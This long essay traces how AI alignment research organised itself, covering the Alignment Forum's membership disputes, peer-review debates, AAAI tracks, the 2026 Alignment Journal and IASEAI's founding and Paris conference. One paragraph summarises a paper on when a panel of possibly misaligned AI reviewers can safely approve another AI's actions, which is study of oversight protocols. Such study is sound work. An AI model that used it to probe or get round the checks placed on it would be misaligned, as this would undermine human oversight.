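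A survey of 34 early users suggested that they wanted to read work from more than one school. They rated how often they wanted to see each kind of post, from 1 (once a year) to 5 (a third of all posts). Theory like MIRI's and CHAI's scored 4.4, machine-learning research like that of OpenAI's and DeepMind's safety teams scored 4.2, and forecasts of when advanced AI might arrive scored 2.2. The respondents had all accepted an invitation to try a shared forum, so they were probably more open to other schools than most.

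The forum's 50 to 100 members could post and comment directly, and everything they wrote also appeared on LessWrong. Anyone else could write on LessWrong, where members and administrators looked for good material to promote to the forum. The author of a promoted post could then join the forum's discussion of it.

To become a member of the forum, an applicant usually needed several existing members to be excited about their work, partly because members could promote other people's posts. Working on alignment professionally wasn't enough. From August 2021, non-members could also submit posts directly to the forum. Administrators aimed to decide on each submission within three days and gave at least a sentence of explanation when they rejected one.

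LessWrong's staff ran the forum and controlled most invitations. At the launch, they planned to appoint moderators from CHAI, DeepMind, OpenAI and MIRI, who could also invite people. By 2021, a board oversaw major decisions, with representatives from the main alignment organisations and some independent members. The FAQ mentions no elections. The forum was a bit like a trade body in that organisations had seats but individual researchers had no vote.

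In just under three years, several hundred researchers contributed about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments to the forum. By comparison, Ragnar Frisch was short of suitable papers for *Econometrica* for about ten years, though a forum post can be much less work than a paper.

### Was the forum open or closed?

In 2021 a PhD student who had failed to become a member published a complaint, *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards*. The student worked on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained model, and had written a review of 70 papers with a forum member, Owen Shen. The student applied three times over several months and got no reply. The student learned that most members got in by posting on LessWrong first only after Shen had to contact the moderators. When the review appeared on the forum, Shen had to answer the comments because the student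 couldn't.

The student thought this would damage alignment's reputation among academics. Candidates for professorships already avoided the subject in their job talks, because they expected it to lose them an offer. Other researchers would take the field even less seriously if they learned they could reach its main forum only through a site about rationality. For the same reason, the student hadn't wanted the review to appear only on LessWrong.

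A forum administrator apologised for the experience and blamed a software bug for the problem with comments, but defended the design. When the team set up the forum, almost every researcher it consulted refused to take part in an open one because the quality of open forums was so low. Earlier alignment forums had usually failed to attract enough regular users, which LessWrong already had. The administrator also argued that alignment researchers held far more of their discussions in public than most academics, and that an outsider who commented on LessWrong would get an answer.

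The student and the administrator meant different things by "closed". The student wanted to take part directly, and found it easier to get a safety paper into an AI conference than a post onto the forum. The administrator was thinking about people outside universities, who would find it easier to write a comment than to join the debate at a conference. Both were probably right about the group they had in mind. The forum was unusually open to talented amateurs with time to spend on LessWrong, but offered much less to academics who needed publications their colleagues would recognise.

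The student also asked for feedback on posts the forum rejected. The administrator estimated that explaining every decision would take two or three full-time staff. Learned societies handle this problem on a much larger scale, mostly with volunteers, as AAAI does with its programme committee.

The administrator admitted that the staff had considered the student's record and found it insufficient, but added that they might have a blind spot about interpretability. Interpretability researchers could publish in ordinary computer science venues, so the staff had missed much of their work. Because a few administrators chose the members, a gap in their reading could keep out a whole line of research.

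### Who would review the work?

The founders had expected readers' ratings to serve as peer review, but many alignment researchers came to want something stricter. The post *Review AI Alignment posts* reports years of conversations with people who wanted more of a review process. Its author had hesitated to create an official one because a field without a paradigm has trouble agreeing on standards of quality. As an experiment, the author asked researchers to take part in LessWrong's annual review, in which users assess and vote on older posts. Users had nominated 88 alignment posts from 2021 for that review.

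Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, replied that a lot of alignment work was conceptually confused or stated its points without arguing for them. He still doubted that reviews would help, because reviewers would have to reason better than the authors to fix those problems, which he thought unlikely. Another commenter objected that reviewers need only make different mistakes from the authors. Shah accepted this but still didn't expect reviewers to catch much.

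Shah also expected reviewers to spend their time on whether a piece of research was worth doing. Academic referees usually settle that question quickly and then check the details, because their field has already decided which problems matter. Alignment researchers had no such agreement. A reviewer who thought only a new mathematical theory could make AI safe might reject an experiment on a language model without looking at its data. Shah thought hardly any work would be uncontroversial outside the small group of researchers who shared its approach.

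This supports the view that referees need a common standard to do their job, but mainly for reviews across schools. Within a school, some review already existed that readers couldn't see. Shah gave authors detailed comments in private, and he estimated that writing them for the public would take perhaps ten times as much work. Alignment researchers later planned a journal of their own.

### Grantmakers and mentors

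Universities and societies usually decide between them who gets to work in a field. Alignment had few university posts, so grantmakers and the people who ran training programmes made many of these decisions.

The first big round of grants followed the Puerto Rico conference. Elon Musk funded a $10 million programme through the Future of Life Institute, and Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, recommended another $1,186,000 for it. Despite the short notice, about 300 teams applied for roughly $100 million. Expert reviewers invited about a quarter of them to submit full proposals, according to the Future of Life Institute (2015). The institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* reports that 37 teams were due to share about $7 million, so about one in eight of the teams that applied was selected.

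The institute also brought its grant recipients together, holding a two-day workshop for them before the 2017 Asilomar conference. *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) lists their talks on how machines could learn human values, how to verify that software behaves as intended, and how to handle uncertainty. The workshop resembled a small scientific meeting, but a funder had picked most of the speakers two years earlier.

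Its programme also included a panel on educating and mentoring AI safety researchers, with Paul Christiano of OpenAI and Anna Salamon of the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills. In February 2018 the Center and MIRI held the first of several workshops on AI risk for computer scientists, according to the *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*.

By early 2022 newcomers could also follow a reading course called AGI Safety Fundamentals or apply to MLAB, a machine-learning bootcamp. The ML Alignment Theory Scholars programme (MATS) had begun to pair newcomers with established researchers. These programmes taught material that few university departments offered. They also gave mentors and organisers a say in who entered the field, since a place could lead to useful contacts and later to a job.

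Nobody was responsible for the curriculum as a whole. One reader who became interested in alignment in late 2021 took the reading list in *Welcome & FAQ!* literally and started with the first item, the series on embedded agency. The reader found it a confusing introduction and did not know that there was much else to read. Another commenter pointed out that the list had nothing on interpretability. A member of the forum's team agreed that the list needed an update and offered to use a paragraph if someone else wrote one.

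A grant or a mentor's approval could get someone started, but neither was a qualification that everyone in the field recognised. Newcomers also depended on a small number of organisations. Someone could join a MIRIx group, get an invitation to a MIRI workshop and then take a job at MIRI, with MIRI deciding each time. The cryptologist Leonard Adleman had been wary of a similar dependence when he protested against the NSA's offer to fund his work. Alignment's funders wanted the research to succeed and had no evident wish to keep it secret, but a researcher whose approach they disliked had few other places to go.

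### The seven functions in 2022

Together, these bodies covered several of the functions on the checklist, though few of them completely.

| Function | Served in 2022? | By whom, and what was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Partly | The Alignment Forum gave its members real rights, but they joined by invitation and the standard was vague |
| Elected government | No | Staff ran the forum, under a board drawn mainly from research organisations |
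| Regular meeting | Mostly | CHAI held a workshop each year, as a university centre and not as a body of members |
| Reviewed publication | Partly | Forum members selected posts, but didn't have to referee them. AI conferences reviewed some alignment papers |
| Recognition of work | Partly | LessWrong users voted on the best older posts, but many of the voters weren't researchers in the field |
| Rules of conduct | No | The Asilomar principles had no procedure for complaints and no sanctions |
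| Collective voice | No | The Asilomar vote came closest, but it recorded the views of people at one conference |

Staff and volunteers could provide a meeting or a place to publish without anyone's permission, but elected leadership requires a list of eligible voters. Although the forum had a list of 50 to 100 members, its administrators had chosen them to curate the site, not to elect leaders. An election among them would have left out most of the people who wrote for the site, as well as researchers who published only at AI conferences.

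Without elections, people who disliked a decision had to persuade those who had made it. The PhD student's complaint got a long and fairly candid reply, and a few months later the forum began to accept direct submissions, although the administrator had earlier argued against a submission queue. Public criticism may have had some effect, but its effect depended on the goodwill of staff whom users could not replace.

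Rules of conduct were missing for a similar reason. Employers could dismiss researchers, funders could refuse further grants and moderators could block posts, but no single body could enforce a code across the field. AAAI's code applied only to alignment researchers who had joined AAAI, and many had no reason to join. If an independent researcher published a method for making models more dangerous, colleagues could object on LessWrong, but nobody in the field could hear a formal complaint.

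## Conference tracks, a planned journal and open letters, 2018 to 2026

AAAI and ACM already had most of what alignment researchers lacked in 2022, including elected officers, codes of conduct and many volunteer referees. From 2018 the two societies made more room for work on AI ethics and safety, and by 2025 AAAI had a conference track for alignment. Some alignment researchers still wanted their own journal, and in 2026 they started one.

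### Space at existing societies

The first AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society took place in 2018, alongside AAAI's main conference. The programme chairs recall in the 2025 programme that AI ethics was then something of a niche topic even among AI researchers (AAAI, 2025). They say the 2018 conference had 57 papers, but their table lists 61 acceptances from 162 submissions.

It had become a separate conference by 2025, when it met in Madrid. The chairs sent 748 papers out for review that year, whereas submissions had stayed below 300 a year until 2023. The programme committee grew even faster, from 44 people in 2018 to 690 in 2025. The chairs accepted 238 papers in 2025, or 32%, compared with 29% in 2023, although one of the welcome notes calls the 2025 selection the most competitive so far.

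The 2026 conference was in Malmö, Sweden, from 12 to 14 October. AAAI (2026) published a proceedings issue titled "Main Track I" the day before the conference opened, so the main track probably no longer fits in one issue.

The Madrid programme had a discussion session called "Alignment with Whom?", but many of the other sessions covered topics such as bias, human rights and AI in the workplace. A researcher with a mathematical proof about when an AI system would let people switch it off might struggle to find suitable referees there.

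ACM also sponsors the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), which first met in 2018. Researchers who present there study, for example, whether a program that ranks job applicants treats men and women alike. While alignment researchers were setting up a website that year, AI ethicists gained two refereed conferences.

AAAI's SafeAI workshop focused more on engineering. For the 2023 conference in Washington, *The AAAI's Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety* (2022) invited papers and talks on safety engineering, ethically aligned design, regulation and standards. The organisers planned to publish the papers through CEUR-WS, a free online series for workshop proceedings, rather than in AAAI's own volumes. Computer scientists usually give workshop papers less weight than conference papers, so SafeAI was more useful for meeting people than for getting a job.

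AAAI went further in 2025, with a special track on AI alignment at its conference in Philadelphia. The accepted papers fill one of the 28 issues of the proceedings. AAAI (2025) lists that issue at 586 pages, or roughly 65 papers at about nine pages each. Four years earlier, according to the student who complained about the Alignment Forum, candidates for professorships had avoided alignment in their job talks. The track allowed such candidates to list refereed alignment papers from the main society for AI researchers.

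AAAI held the track again in 2026, but the conference's organisers decide whether to keep it. Alignment researchers who join AAAI can vote for its councilors, but they are probably a small minority and have no reserved seats.

Researchers who wanted a meeting only about alignment still depended on nonprofits. FAR.AI, a research organisation, held its *London Alignment Workshop* (2026) on 2 and 3 March, after workshops in San Diego, Singapore, Vienna, New Orleans and San Francisco. The four members of the programme committee came from FAR.AI, Google DeepMind, the University of Illinois and The Future Society, a policy nonprofit.

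### A journal for alignment

Some alignment researchers had discussed a journal in response to an earlier proposal, *The case for a journal of AI alignment*. One participant thought it was very hard to get deep feedback on work that appeared only as a preprint or on the Alignment Forum. Another, who had published in physics, doubted that a journal would help. They said the only useful referee comment they had ever received was about a typo in an equation, and the rest was gatekeeping.

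In 2026 Jess Riedel, a researcher at NTT Research, and Dan MacKinlay, formerly of Australia's national IT laboratory, announced on LessWrong that they were setting up a peer-reviewed alignment journal. They thought each existing venue had a serious weakness. Established journals were slow and often run by people who didn't know the alignment literature. Machine-learning conferences focused too much on short-term gains in performance, and their referees were rushed. On forums, only the most popular posts got expert scrutiny.

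The organisers considered a conference but chose a journal, because authors could then submit at any time of year and there would be no event to run. The founders of the Alignment Forum had decided against both in 2018.

The first submissions were due in April 2026 at the earliest, but the organisers needed longer. They began by inviting selected papers. On 22 October, MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* that anyone could submit. Afterwards, the journal's homepage listed four papers under review and none published. Those four needed nine reviewers in total and had three.

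One of these papers gives conditions under which a person can safely let a panel of AI systems approve another AI system's actions, even if every reviewer on the panel might be misaligned. In the simplest version, an action goes ahead only if every reviewer prefers it to a default. Suppose the person's utility (a number for how good an outcome is) equals a weighted sum of the reviewers' utilities, with no negative weights. Then an approved action can't leave the person worse off than the default, even if no single reviewer has the person's goals. The panel can also safely approve actions despite a fixed number of objections, if a similar condition still holds after removing any group of that many reviewers.

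According to the Alignment Journal's statement of scope, a paper's main claim should still matter if a particular model, dataset or benchmark disappeared. The claim could be a theorem, a proof that something is impossible, or "a conceptual argument precise enough to be wrong". The editors also want negative results, including failed attempts to formalise an idea, if the author can explain the failure.

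They expect to reject many other kinds of paper without review, including benchmarks, tests of a model's abilities that offer no theoretical advance, and interpretability papers that report findings about a model but make no formal claim about what such findings can establish. They welcome rigorous experiments on misalignment in leading models. But a researcher who trains a model to behave better and measures the improvement would probably have to publish elsewhere, although most people would call that alignment research.

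The journal's narrow scope may help with Rohin Shah's worry that reviewers would argue about whether research was worth doing. The editors ask for correct claims and real insight, but a paper only has to be the most valuable thing to read for "at least some alignment researchers", so a referee can accept a paper that researchers from other schools of thought would find useless. The editors can also avoid some disputes by choosing subjects in which referees already know how to check a proof.

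Some readers of the announcement thought this left out too much. One argued that most of the key questions in alignment are philosophical and asked whether the journal would take speculative philosophy, even if the author's ideas weren't yet clear. The organisers replied that publishing in fields with less objective standards is risky for a new technical journal, because even a slight impression of softness could hurt it. They also admitted that there's no point in starting a journal that excludes the work that matters. The later statement of scope covers moral philosophy, including metaethics, but says papers on the ethics, governance and social effects of AI are unlikely to be reviewed for now.

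Another reader questioned the name, arguing that the planned scope looked more like theoretical AI safety. In this reader's view, alignment means giving an AI system human values, and much of the relevant theory isn't about that. The reader's own research was partly about which AI systems would be safe even without human values, because they would pursue their goals with restraint. The objection is awkward for anyone starting an alignment society, who would have to decide whether this reader belonged in it.

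### Paying and naming reviewers

Most academic referees work anonymously and for free. Riedel and MacKinlay thought this was why reviews were often late and shallow, so they planned to pay reviewers and, by default, name them when a paper was accepted. Reviewers would stay anonymous until then so that they could criticise senior colleagues without fear of revenge.

Under its current plans, the Alignment Journal might pay reviewers roughly $500 to $2,000 per review. In one possible scheme, a reviewer would get $100 plus $20 a page, double that for an excellent review, and another $100 for each week the review arrives before a four-week deadline. An ordinary review of a 20-page paper, delivered a week early, would earn $600. The organisers think an average of about $3,000 per paper for reviewers is reasonable, given that a typical research paper in the United States costs $50,000 to $200,000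 to produce.

One of the reviewers also writes a "reviewer abstract", which appears next to the authors' own. It covers the paper's strengths and weaknesses and who should read it. Referees usually tell the editor these things in private, and readers learn only that the journal accepted the paper. The authors don't have to agree with the reviewer abstract, but they can withdraw the paper if they find the abstract unacceptable and can't get it changed.

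The organisers had tried both ideas at ODYSSEY, a 2025 conference on mathematical approaches to alignment. It offered $200 for a useful review, $400 for an excellent one and $100 for a reviewer abstract. The total cost was about $850 per paper. Authors and reviewers rarely quarrelled over the abstracts, though the organisers had expected them to. In one abstract, the philosopher Daniel Herrmann praised a paper on decision theory for making a vague idea precise, but warned that its theorems rested on strong assumptions and that people hoping for new mathematics might be disappointed by the proofs.

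It's less clear that the payments worked. ODYSSEY's reviewers sent their first reports promptly but were slower to reply to authors after the conference. The organisers couldn't tell whether the first reports were prompt because of the payments or the conference deadline. When they described the trial, they hadn't yet paid anyone or asked reviewers what they thought of it.

Paying reviewers could also lead editors to overpay their friends, and academics outside the field might suspect that researchers were pocketing charitable money. Some of the best-qualified reviewers can't accept payment, including many government employees and foreign students on certain visas. The organisers would let them give the money to a charity, but admit that this is a much weaker incentive.

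They also hope to save reviewers time through automation. Language models would flag errors that are easy to check, suggest reviewers and compare a reviewer's comments with what the paper says. Reviewers may use these models too. If the journal commissions an automated report on a paper, the editors will probably withhold it until the reviewers have submitted theirs, so that it doesn't influence them.

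Language models also make it easy to write bad papers. One commenter suggested that authors put down a deposit, which reviewers would keep if they rejected the paper as worthless. Riedel pointed to *Quantum*, a physics journal that waives its fee for anyone who asks and still hadn't received more bad submissions than it could handle. Its editors seemed to keep up by rejecting weak papers before review.

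### Who controls the journal

Riedel and MacKinlay promised from the start to hand the journal over to an editorial board, and they have done so for scholarly decisions. Eight senior editors now decide by consensus what the journal covers and what it accepts, while the two founders, as managing editors, still run its operations and strategy. The editors come from universities such as MIT and Stanford and from alignment nonprofits, and one also leads a team at Google DeepMind. The journal also has seven advisers, including Paul Christiano and Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician who won a Fields Medal in 2026. Advisers have no say over individual papers, but one may agree to hear complaints against the editors.

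The senior editors also appoint and remove one another, so the journal has no elected governing body. This is meant to last until they adopt a formal system. The Econometric Society, by comparison, had an elected council before it had a journal.

The journal legally belongs to Principles of Intelligence, a nonprofit that runs a research fellowship, but is expected to become independent later. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors, paid for the first year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund added money, and NTT Research, where Riedel works, provided in-kind support. The journal has more funders than *Econometrica* did, but its funding covers less time than the three years Alfred Cowles promised *Econometrica*.

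A commenter asked what would happen if AI companies offered to fund the journal in the hope of making tests of their models' abilities more prestigious. One organiser thought the risk of bias would outweigh the benefit of such money, but was more open to personal donations from company employees, many of whom would presumably have views about which research deserves prestige. The organisers said they wanted a broad base of donors, which would make it easier for the journal to refuse a difficult one.

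If the journal succeeds, it will give alignment researchers their own reviewed publication, at least for theory. The organisers also plan awards, such as a paper of the year, which could give some recognition to researchers' work. But the journal's readers and authors aren't members and have no vote on the editors or on anything else.

### Open letters

Researchers have often relied on open letters to speak as a group, which conference tracks and journals don't let them do. *Pacing the Frontier*, published in July 2026, had more than 1,100 signatories at launch. Such letters are common enough that the Center for AI Safety's AI Safety Newsletter covered two on the future of AI in one issue that August.

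Letters have some advantages. The organisers don't need a constitution or an office, and people from rival companies and universities can sign the same text without agreeing on anything else. Readers can also look up the names. A letter signed by several famous professors can quickly show a doubtful minister that serious researchers are worried about AI.

The number of signatures is harder to interpret. A count of 1,100 doesn't show how many people read the letter and refused to sign, or how many of the signatories know much about AI. Suppose a society of 3,000 alignment researchers voted on the same text, with 1,100 in favour and 700 against. A minister would then know that the field was divided, which a list of supporters can't show.

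A letter also can't change in response to an offer. If signatories ask for a limit on the size of new models and a government proposes compulsory inspections instead, nobody can accept or refuse for them, because they agreed only to the text. The organisers could ask everyone again, but by then the government might have turned to other matters. A standing body could reply within days, send someone to the next meeting and ask a year later whether the inspections had happened.

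A campaign group with paid staff could also do most of this, but elected officers can claim to represent researchers, who can vote them out if they misuse that claim. A government that wanted one alignment researcher on an advisory committee could ask a society to nominate someone. Today it would have to pick the person itself or ask a company or nonprofit, and other researchers could fairly object that they had no part in the choice.

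Elected officers would also have trouble when members disagreed. In November 2026 the AI Safety Newsletter reported a clash over strategy among advocates of AI safety. People who dislike an open letter can decline to sign it, but members who disliked a society's official position would have to put up with it, campaign to change it or resign. Conservation biologists had similar trouble over advocacy, even though they agreed that species shouldn't go extinct.

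### Other membership bodies

Several existing bodies have members and deal with AI safety, ethics or a neighbouring subject. They differ most in who can join.

| Body | Who may join | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| AAAI | Anyone interested in AI research and development | Elects officers, runs conferences, publishes papers and gives awards, for AI as a whole |
| IAAIL | Anyone interested in AI and law, for free | Runs conferences and a journal, and supports PhD students |
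| Partnership on AI | Universities, civil society groups, companies and other organisations | Brings its members together and publishes guidance on AI |
| Frontier Model Forum | Companies that develop advanced AI | Lets members share work on safety |
| Alignment Forum | Individual researchers, by invitation or after administrators promote their work | Hosts discussion of alignment research |

The Partnership on AI calls itself a nonprofit community of academic, civil society and industry organisations. Individual researchers can take part through its SAIGE Council, a group of expert advisers chaired by the partnership's chief executive. The first 13 members included the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, people from OpenAI, Microsoft and Hugging Face, and academics from several countries. The council advises the partnership but doesn't govern it. Researchers can therefore have some influence through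 an employer or as advisers, but they can't join and vote as individuals.

The Partnership also covers far more than alignment. The council's five subjects are AI agents, how people interact with AI, the environment, democracy and connection, and labour. Alignment researchers could contribute to the first two, but would have little reason to treat the Partnership as their own society.

Alignment researchers lack a learned society, and philosophers of AI are closer to having one. Their Society for the Philosophy of AI has an official open-access journal, *Philosophy of AI*, which Vincent Müller co-founded. The journal takes papers with a broadly analytic approach, on topics from ethics to theoretical philosophy. Philosophers can evidently share a society and a journal even when they disagree about whether a machine could have a mind.

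None of these bodies is devoted solely to alignment. They are only some of the better-known ones, so there could be a small or recent alignment society that isn't among them. A group as informal as IAAIL could start with little more than a mailing list.

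## The founding of IASEAI and its first conference, 2023 to February 2025

IASEAI's founders were responding to slow progress in talks between governments, and they held their first conference just before a summit of world leaders. Most founders of the older learned societies had wanted somewhere to publish or a way to coordinate their meetings.

### From Bletchley Park to incorporation

In November 2023 the British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration acknowledging that the most advanced AI models could do catastrophic harm. The CDAC Network, a humanitarian body that later became an IASEAI affiliate, traces IASEAI's origins to this summit. By its account, momentum towards cooperation between governments had stalled by May 2024, when a steering committee led by Stuart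 Russell started work on a new body. Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, directs CHAI and co-wrote a standard AI textbook. The association incorporated as a nonprofit in November 2024.

Surf Wiki's *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI*, a copy of an encyclopedia entry, lists fourteen people on the steering committee besides Russell. They include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern machine learning; two researchers from Tsinghua University in Beijing; Kate Crawford, who studies the social and environmental harms of AI; and the sociologist Alondra Nelson. Other members led think tanks, and two worked for Microsoft and IBM. The committee was much more varied than the three mathematically minded economists who organised the Econometric Society.

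Three of the fourteen committee members, Eric Horvitz, Francesca Rossi and Bart Selman, have served as president of AAAI. They knew from experience what a learned society could do, but helped start a body with a different purpose. Another member, Max Tegmark, is president of the Future of Life Institute, which gave the new association $1.85 million for general support. The institute announced the grant in *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* (2025), five days before the first conference.

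### What the association was for

According to the grant announcement, IASEAI's mission is to ensure that AI systems "are guaranteed to operate safely and ethically". The association also aims to shape policy, promote research, and build understanding and a community. A learned society could have most of these aims, but it would usually put research first.

Affiliates have described IASEAI's purpose differently. According to the CDAC Network, the founders wanted "a global civil-society voice", meaning one independent of governments and companies, and the association pushes for rules that go beyond industry self-regulation. The University of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI instead mentions research, collaboration and dialogue. Each affiliate may have emphasised the part closest to its own work.

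Russell has explained the need for the association mainly in political terms. At a webinar in January 2026, summarised in Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell on Why AI Safety Needs a Voice Beyond Big Tech* (2026), he said that American politicians of both parties took the risks of AI seriously until the 2024 election, and that venture capitalists then pushed for deregulation, first through Donald Trump and later through the rest of the Republican party. He also said that technology companies asked for regulation in public while their lobbyists tried to weaken the EU's AI Act. "We don't have 20 trillion dollars of capital behind us," Russell said of IASEAI, but he thought its position was much closer to most people's.

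The steering committee started work six months before the election, so the political change that followed can't be the original reason for the association. Learned societies usually expect governments to listen to them because their members know the subject. Russell's account shows that, to gain influence for the association, he was also relying on polls in which the public worried about jobs, children and machines more intelligent than people.

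The word "guaranteed" in the mission reflects a technical aim. At the webinar, Russell compared AI companies to airlines that breed giant birds instead of building planes. The birds keep eating passengers, and when a regulator asks for proof of safety, the airlines reply that they can't offer any because they don't know how the birds work. He suggested limiting the risk of human extinction to perhaps one in 100 million per year. Nobody can currently show that a large language model meets such a limit, and Russell suspects that training huge, opaque models may never make that possible. Many alignment researchers work on making such models behave better, so they could support the association's purpose and still disagree with its president about which research is worth doing.

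### Two days in Paris

IASEAI held its first conference on 6 and 7 February 2025, less than three months after it incorporated. It met at the Paris headquarters of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. *Artificial intelligence update and media planner* (OECD, 2025) listed the OECD's secretary-general, Mathias Cormann, among the speakers.

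Attendance was free but by invitation only. Applicants had to send either an abstract for a talk or poster, or a statement of interest, according to the announcement in the Civic Tech Field Guide, *Conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)*. The statement of interest let officials, journalists and campaigners apply without research to present.

The conference had more than 40 talks, according to *The path to safe, ethical AI*, published by the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute. ICT4Peace, a foundation that took part, lists a track on alignment alongside others on global coordination, safety engineering, manipulation, interpretability and the control of real systems.

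Russell opened the conference by saying that humanity was about to board a plane that had to stay in the air forever, with no safety standards in place. Anca Dragan, who led safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, argued that there was "a clear technical path to misalignment". Benjamin Hilton of the UK's AI Safety Institute presented safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers already use them in other high-risk industries.

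Geoffrey Hinton, who had recently won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, spoke remotely about whether AI systems understand what they say. Researchers who get this wrong may misjudge what the systems can do. Hinton thought researchers urgently needed to agree on the question, and compared their divisions to early disputes over climate change. He argued that language models adjust the meaning of words to fit the context, much as brains do. He answered critics who dismiss this as autocomplete by saying that people also reconstruct their memories, often getting details wrong while keeping the overall meaning. He thought the main difference was that AI systems can exchange trillions of bits at once, while people pass on knowledge slowly.

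One of the most technical alignment talks was by Evi Micha, on how developers learn what people want from a model. In a common method, people compare pairs of answers, and developers use the comparisons to train a reward function, which scores new answers. The usual statistical model, named after Bradley, Terry and Luce, assumes that the chance of someone preferring answer A to answer B depends on the difference between their scores, r(A) and r(B):

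P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

If the scores are equal, the chance is one half. When people disagree, fitting one set of scores to everyone's comparisons is a kind of election, so Micha judged the method by the standards of social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine people's preferences. One standard is that if everyone prefers A to B, the group's ranking should put A above B. Micha showed that the Bradley-Terry-Luce model fails some basic standards of this kind and proposed new rules for learning the scores.

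Giada Pistilli, an ethicist at Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models, presented a dataset at the conference for studying which cultural values language models express. SCTY's *AI at a Crossroads* (2025), an attendee's account, says her poster raised the problem of whose values should guide alignment when even ideas of human rights differ between cultures. Micha's rules could make the count of preferences fairer, but somebody would still have to decide whose preferences to include.

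Other speakers had less to do with alignment research. Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace laureate, described being targeted for her data-driven reporting. Crawford warned that making AI more efficient can increase its total use of resources, because people use it more. The economist Joseph Stiglitz compared AI to companies whose interests conflict with society's. He thought regulation could help but never perfectly, and said "getting alignment is essentially impossible". He was talking about whether AI would serve the common good, a much broader question than whether a model does what its designers or users intend.

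The two sides agreed most clearly on limits to AI development. Margaret Mitchell, Hugging Face's chief ethics scientist, said developers shouldn't build fully autonomous AI agents. Bengio and Tegmark wanted companies to build tools under strict controls instead of pursuing artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people in every field). *Lessons From The Inaugural Conference Of The International Association*, an account by the research firm Forrester, reports that the leading speakers overwhelmingly agreed that nobody should pursue such systems without knowing how to control them.

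Participants disagreed more about fairness. Some thought developers could never remove bias from AI and would have to accept it. Derek Leben, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, proposed combining several measures of fairness and ranking them by importance, drawing on John Rawls's philosophy of justice. Although participants couldn't agree on how to measure bias, Forrester found wide support for involving the people a system affects.

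### How many people attended

The CDAC Network reports that the conference "drew thousands of participants". That figure probably includes people who watched online, since attending in person required an invitation and the OECD also listed the event as an all-day livestream. The association's second conference, in 2026, brought together more than 800 researchers, according to Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm On AI Safety*, and the first is unlikely to have had several times as many people attending in person.

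The AI Action Summit, which began three days after the conference ended, may also have caused confusion. Dawn's *Scientists’ conference kicks off global AI summit in Paris* (2025) reported that thousands of people were expected at the summit. Most plausibly, hundreds of people attended IASEAI's conference in person and the rest followed it online. Even a few hundred would be many more than the sixteen people who founded the Econometric Society, although those sixteen could vote on a constitution and elect a council.

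### The call to action

On the last day of the conference, IASEAI issued a ten-point call to action for lawmakers, academics and the public, based on the research and discussions there. The Schwartz Reisman Institute and Surf Wiki describe five of IASEAI's demands, some of which go further beyond a scholarly society's usual business than others.

| Demand | Mainly concerns | Could a purely scholarly society have issued it? |
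|---|---|---|
| Recognise the significance of new developments in AI | Research | Yes. Researchers can judge what is new and why it matters |
| Increase publicly funded research | Research | Yes. Scholarly societies often ask for this |
| Cooperate globally | Regulation | Probably, if it meant sharing research or technical advice |
| Prevent AI from disrupting institutions and society | Regulation | Only in part. Researchers can predict disruption, but deciding what to protect is a political choice |
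| Adopt binding safety standards | Regulation and company conduct | Not without taking a side on whether to regulate |

A purely scholarly society could therefore have easily issued two of the five demands, and probably a third. The demand for binding standards goes furthest, because such standards would apply to companies whether or not their researchers belonged to any association. AAAI's code has a clause on unpredictable systems, but it applies only to AAAI's members.

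IASEAI issued the call in its own name, which the organisers of open letters can't do for their signatories. It's less clear whose views the call represented. Accounts of the Paris conference mention deliberations but no vote like the one at Asilomar in 2017. The conference organisers had also chosen whom to invite, so even unanimous agreement there would have been weak evidence of what AI researchers in general thought.

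Alongside the call, Russell warned that highly capable AI would probably be the biggest event in human history, and that the world had to make sure it wasn't the last. He said the cooperative spirit of the AI summits gave him hope.

### What the summit did

The AI Action Summit took place on 10 and 11 February. Delegations had only a weekend to read IASEAI's call, and diplomats usually settle most of a summit's declaration in advance, so the call was better timed to attract attention than to change the declaration.

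Sixty countries, including France, China and India, signed a declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, according to human factors expert Paul Salmon in the University of the Sunshine Coast's *Safety at risk as people cling to five comforting AI myths*. The wording was closer to Crawford's concerns than to Bengio's. The United Kingdom refused to sign because it thought the declaration didn't adequately address global governance and national security. The United States also refused, and its vice president, J.D. Vance, criticised Europe for regulating too much. *The Difference Between “AI Safety” and “Responsible AI”* (2025) quotes him telling the summit, "I'm not here to talk about AI safety."

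In that letter, the education company DeepLearning.AI argues that AI isn't inherently unsafe and that people should talk about "responsible AI" rather than "AI safety". Mark MacCarthy, who teaches at Georgetown University, titled his article on the summit *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance* (2025). Some people who cared about how companies used AI were evidently glad that safety lost its place on the agenda.

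IASEAI gave Russell a new platform. The Taipei Times (2025) identified him as the association's coordinator when it reported his fear of weapons that select whom to attack without human input. He said governments were responsible for setting up safeguards. In the same report, Tegmark said governments should treat AI like other industries and require companies to show that a system is safe before building it, as with a nuclear reactor.

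Attendees mainly criticized the conference for who was missing. *IASEAI '25* (2025), by a representative of the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, describes a meeting mostly of people already committed to AI safety. The representative thought attendees also needed to debate people who opposed regulation because they worried about national security, economic competition or government power. Forrester regretted the absence of companies that buy AI, which could demand safer products from their suppliers. Both criticisms make more sense for a body that wants to change what governments and companies do than for a learned society, whose meetings are supposed to be for people in the field.

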